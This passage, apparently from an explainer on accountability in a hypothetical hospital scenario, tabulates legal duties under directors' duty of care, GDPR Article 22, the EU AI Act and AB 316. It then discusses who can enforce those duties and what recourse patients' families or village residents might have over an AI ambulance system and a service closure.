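|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty of care | Each board member | A duty to understand the case for closure before voting |
| GDPR Article 22 | Whoever makes the automated decision about a patient | A duty to provide a person who can intervene when she contests it |
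| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The developer of the ambulance system and the hospital | A power for trained staff to override or stop it |
| AB 316 | Anyone sued for developing, modifying or using the AI | No new duty to compensate, but one fewer way to avoid it |

A member owes the duty in the first row to the organisation, not to the people its decisions affect. Bekier and Martin breached duties they owed to Star, and a regulator brought the case. If the hospital's members voted without reading the safety report, the hospital or a regulator might act against them, but the baby's parents generally could not use that duty to demand an explanation or money. The parents would need a separate claim, such as negligence.

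The European rights to an explanation do not help much with the closure either. They belong to individuals who are the subject of a decision, and the residents of a remote village have lost a service without anyone making a decision about them individually. If the hospital is a public body, they may be able to ask a court to review whether the board consulted them and considered the relevant factors. Otherwise, the chair's duty to give reasons in the town hall is mostly moral, unless the town has written it into the terms of the office.
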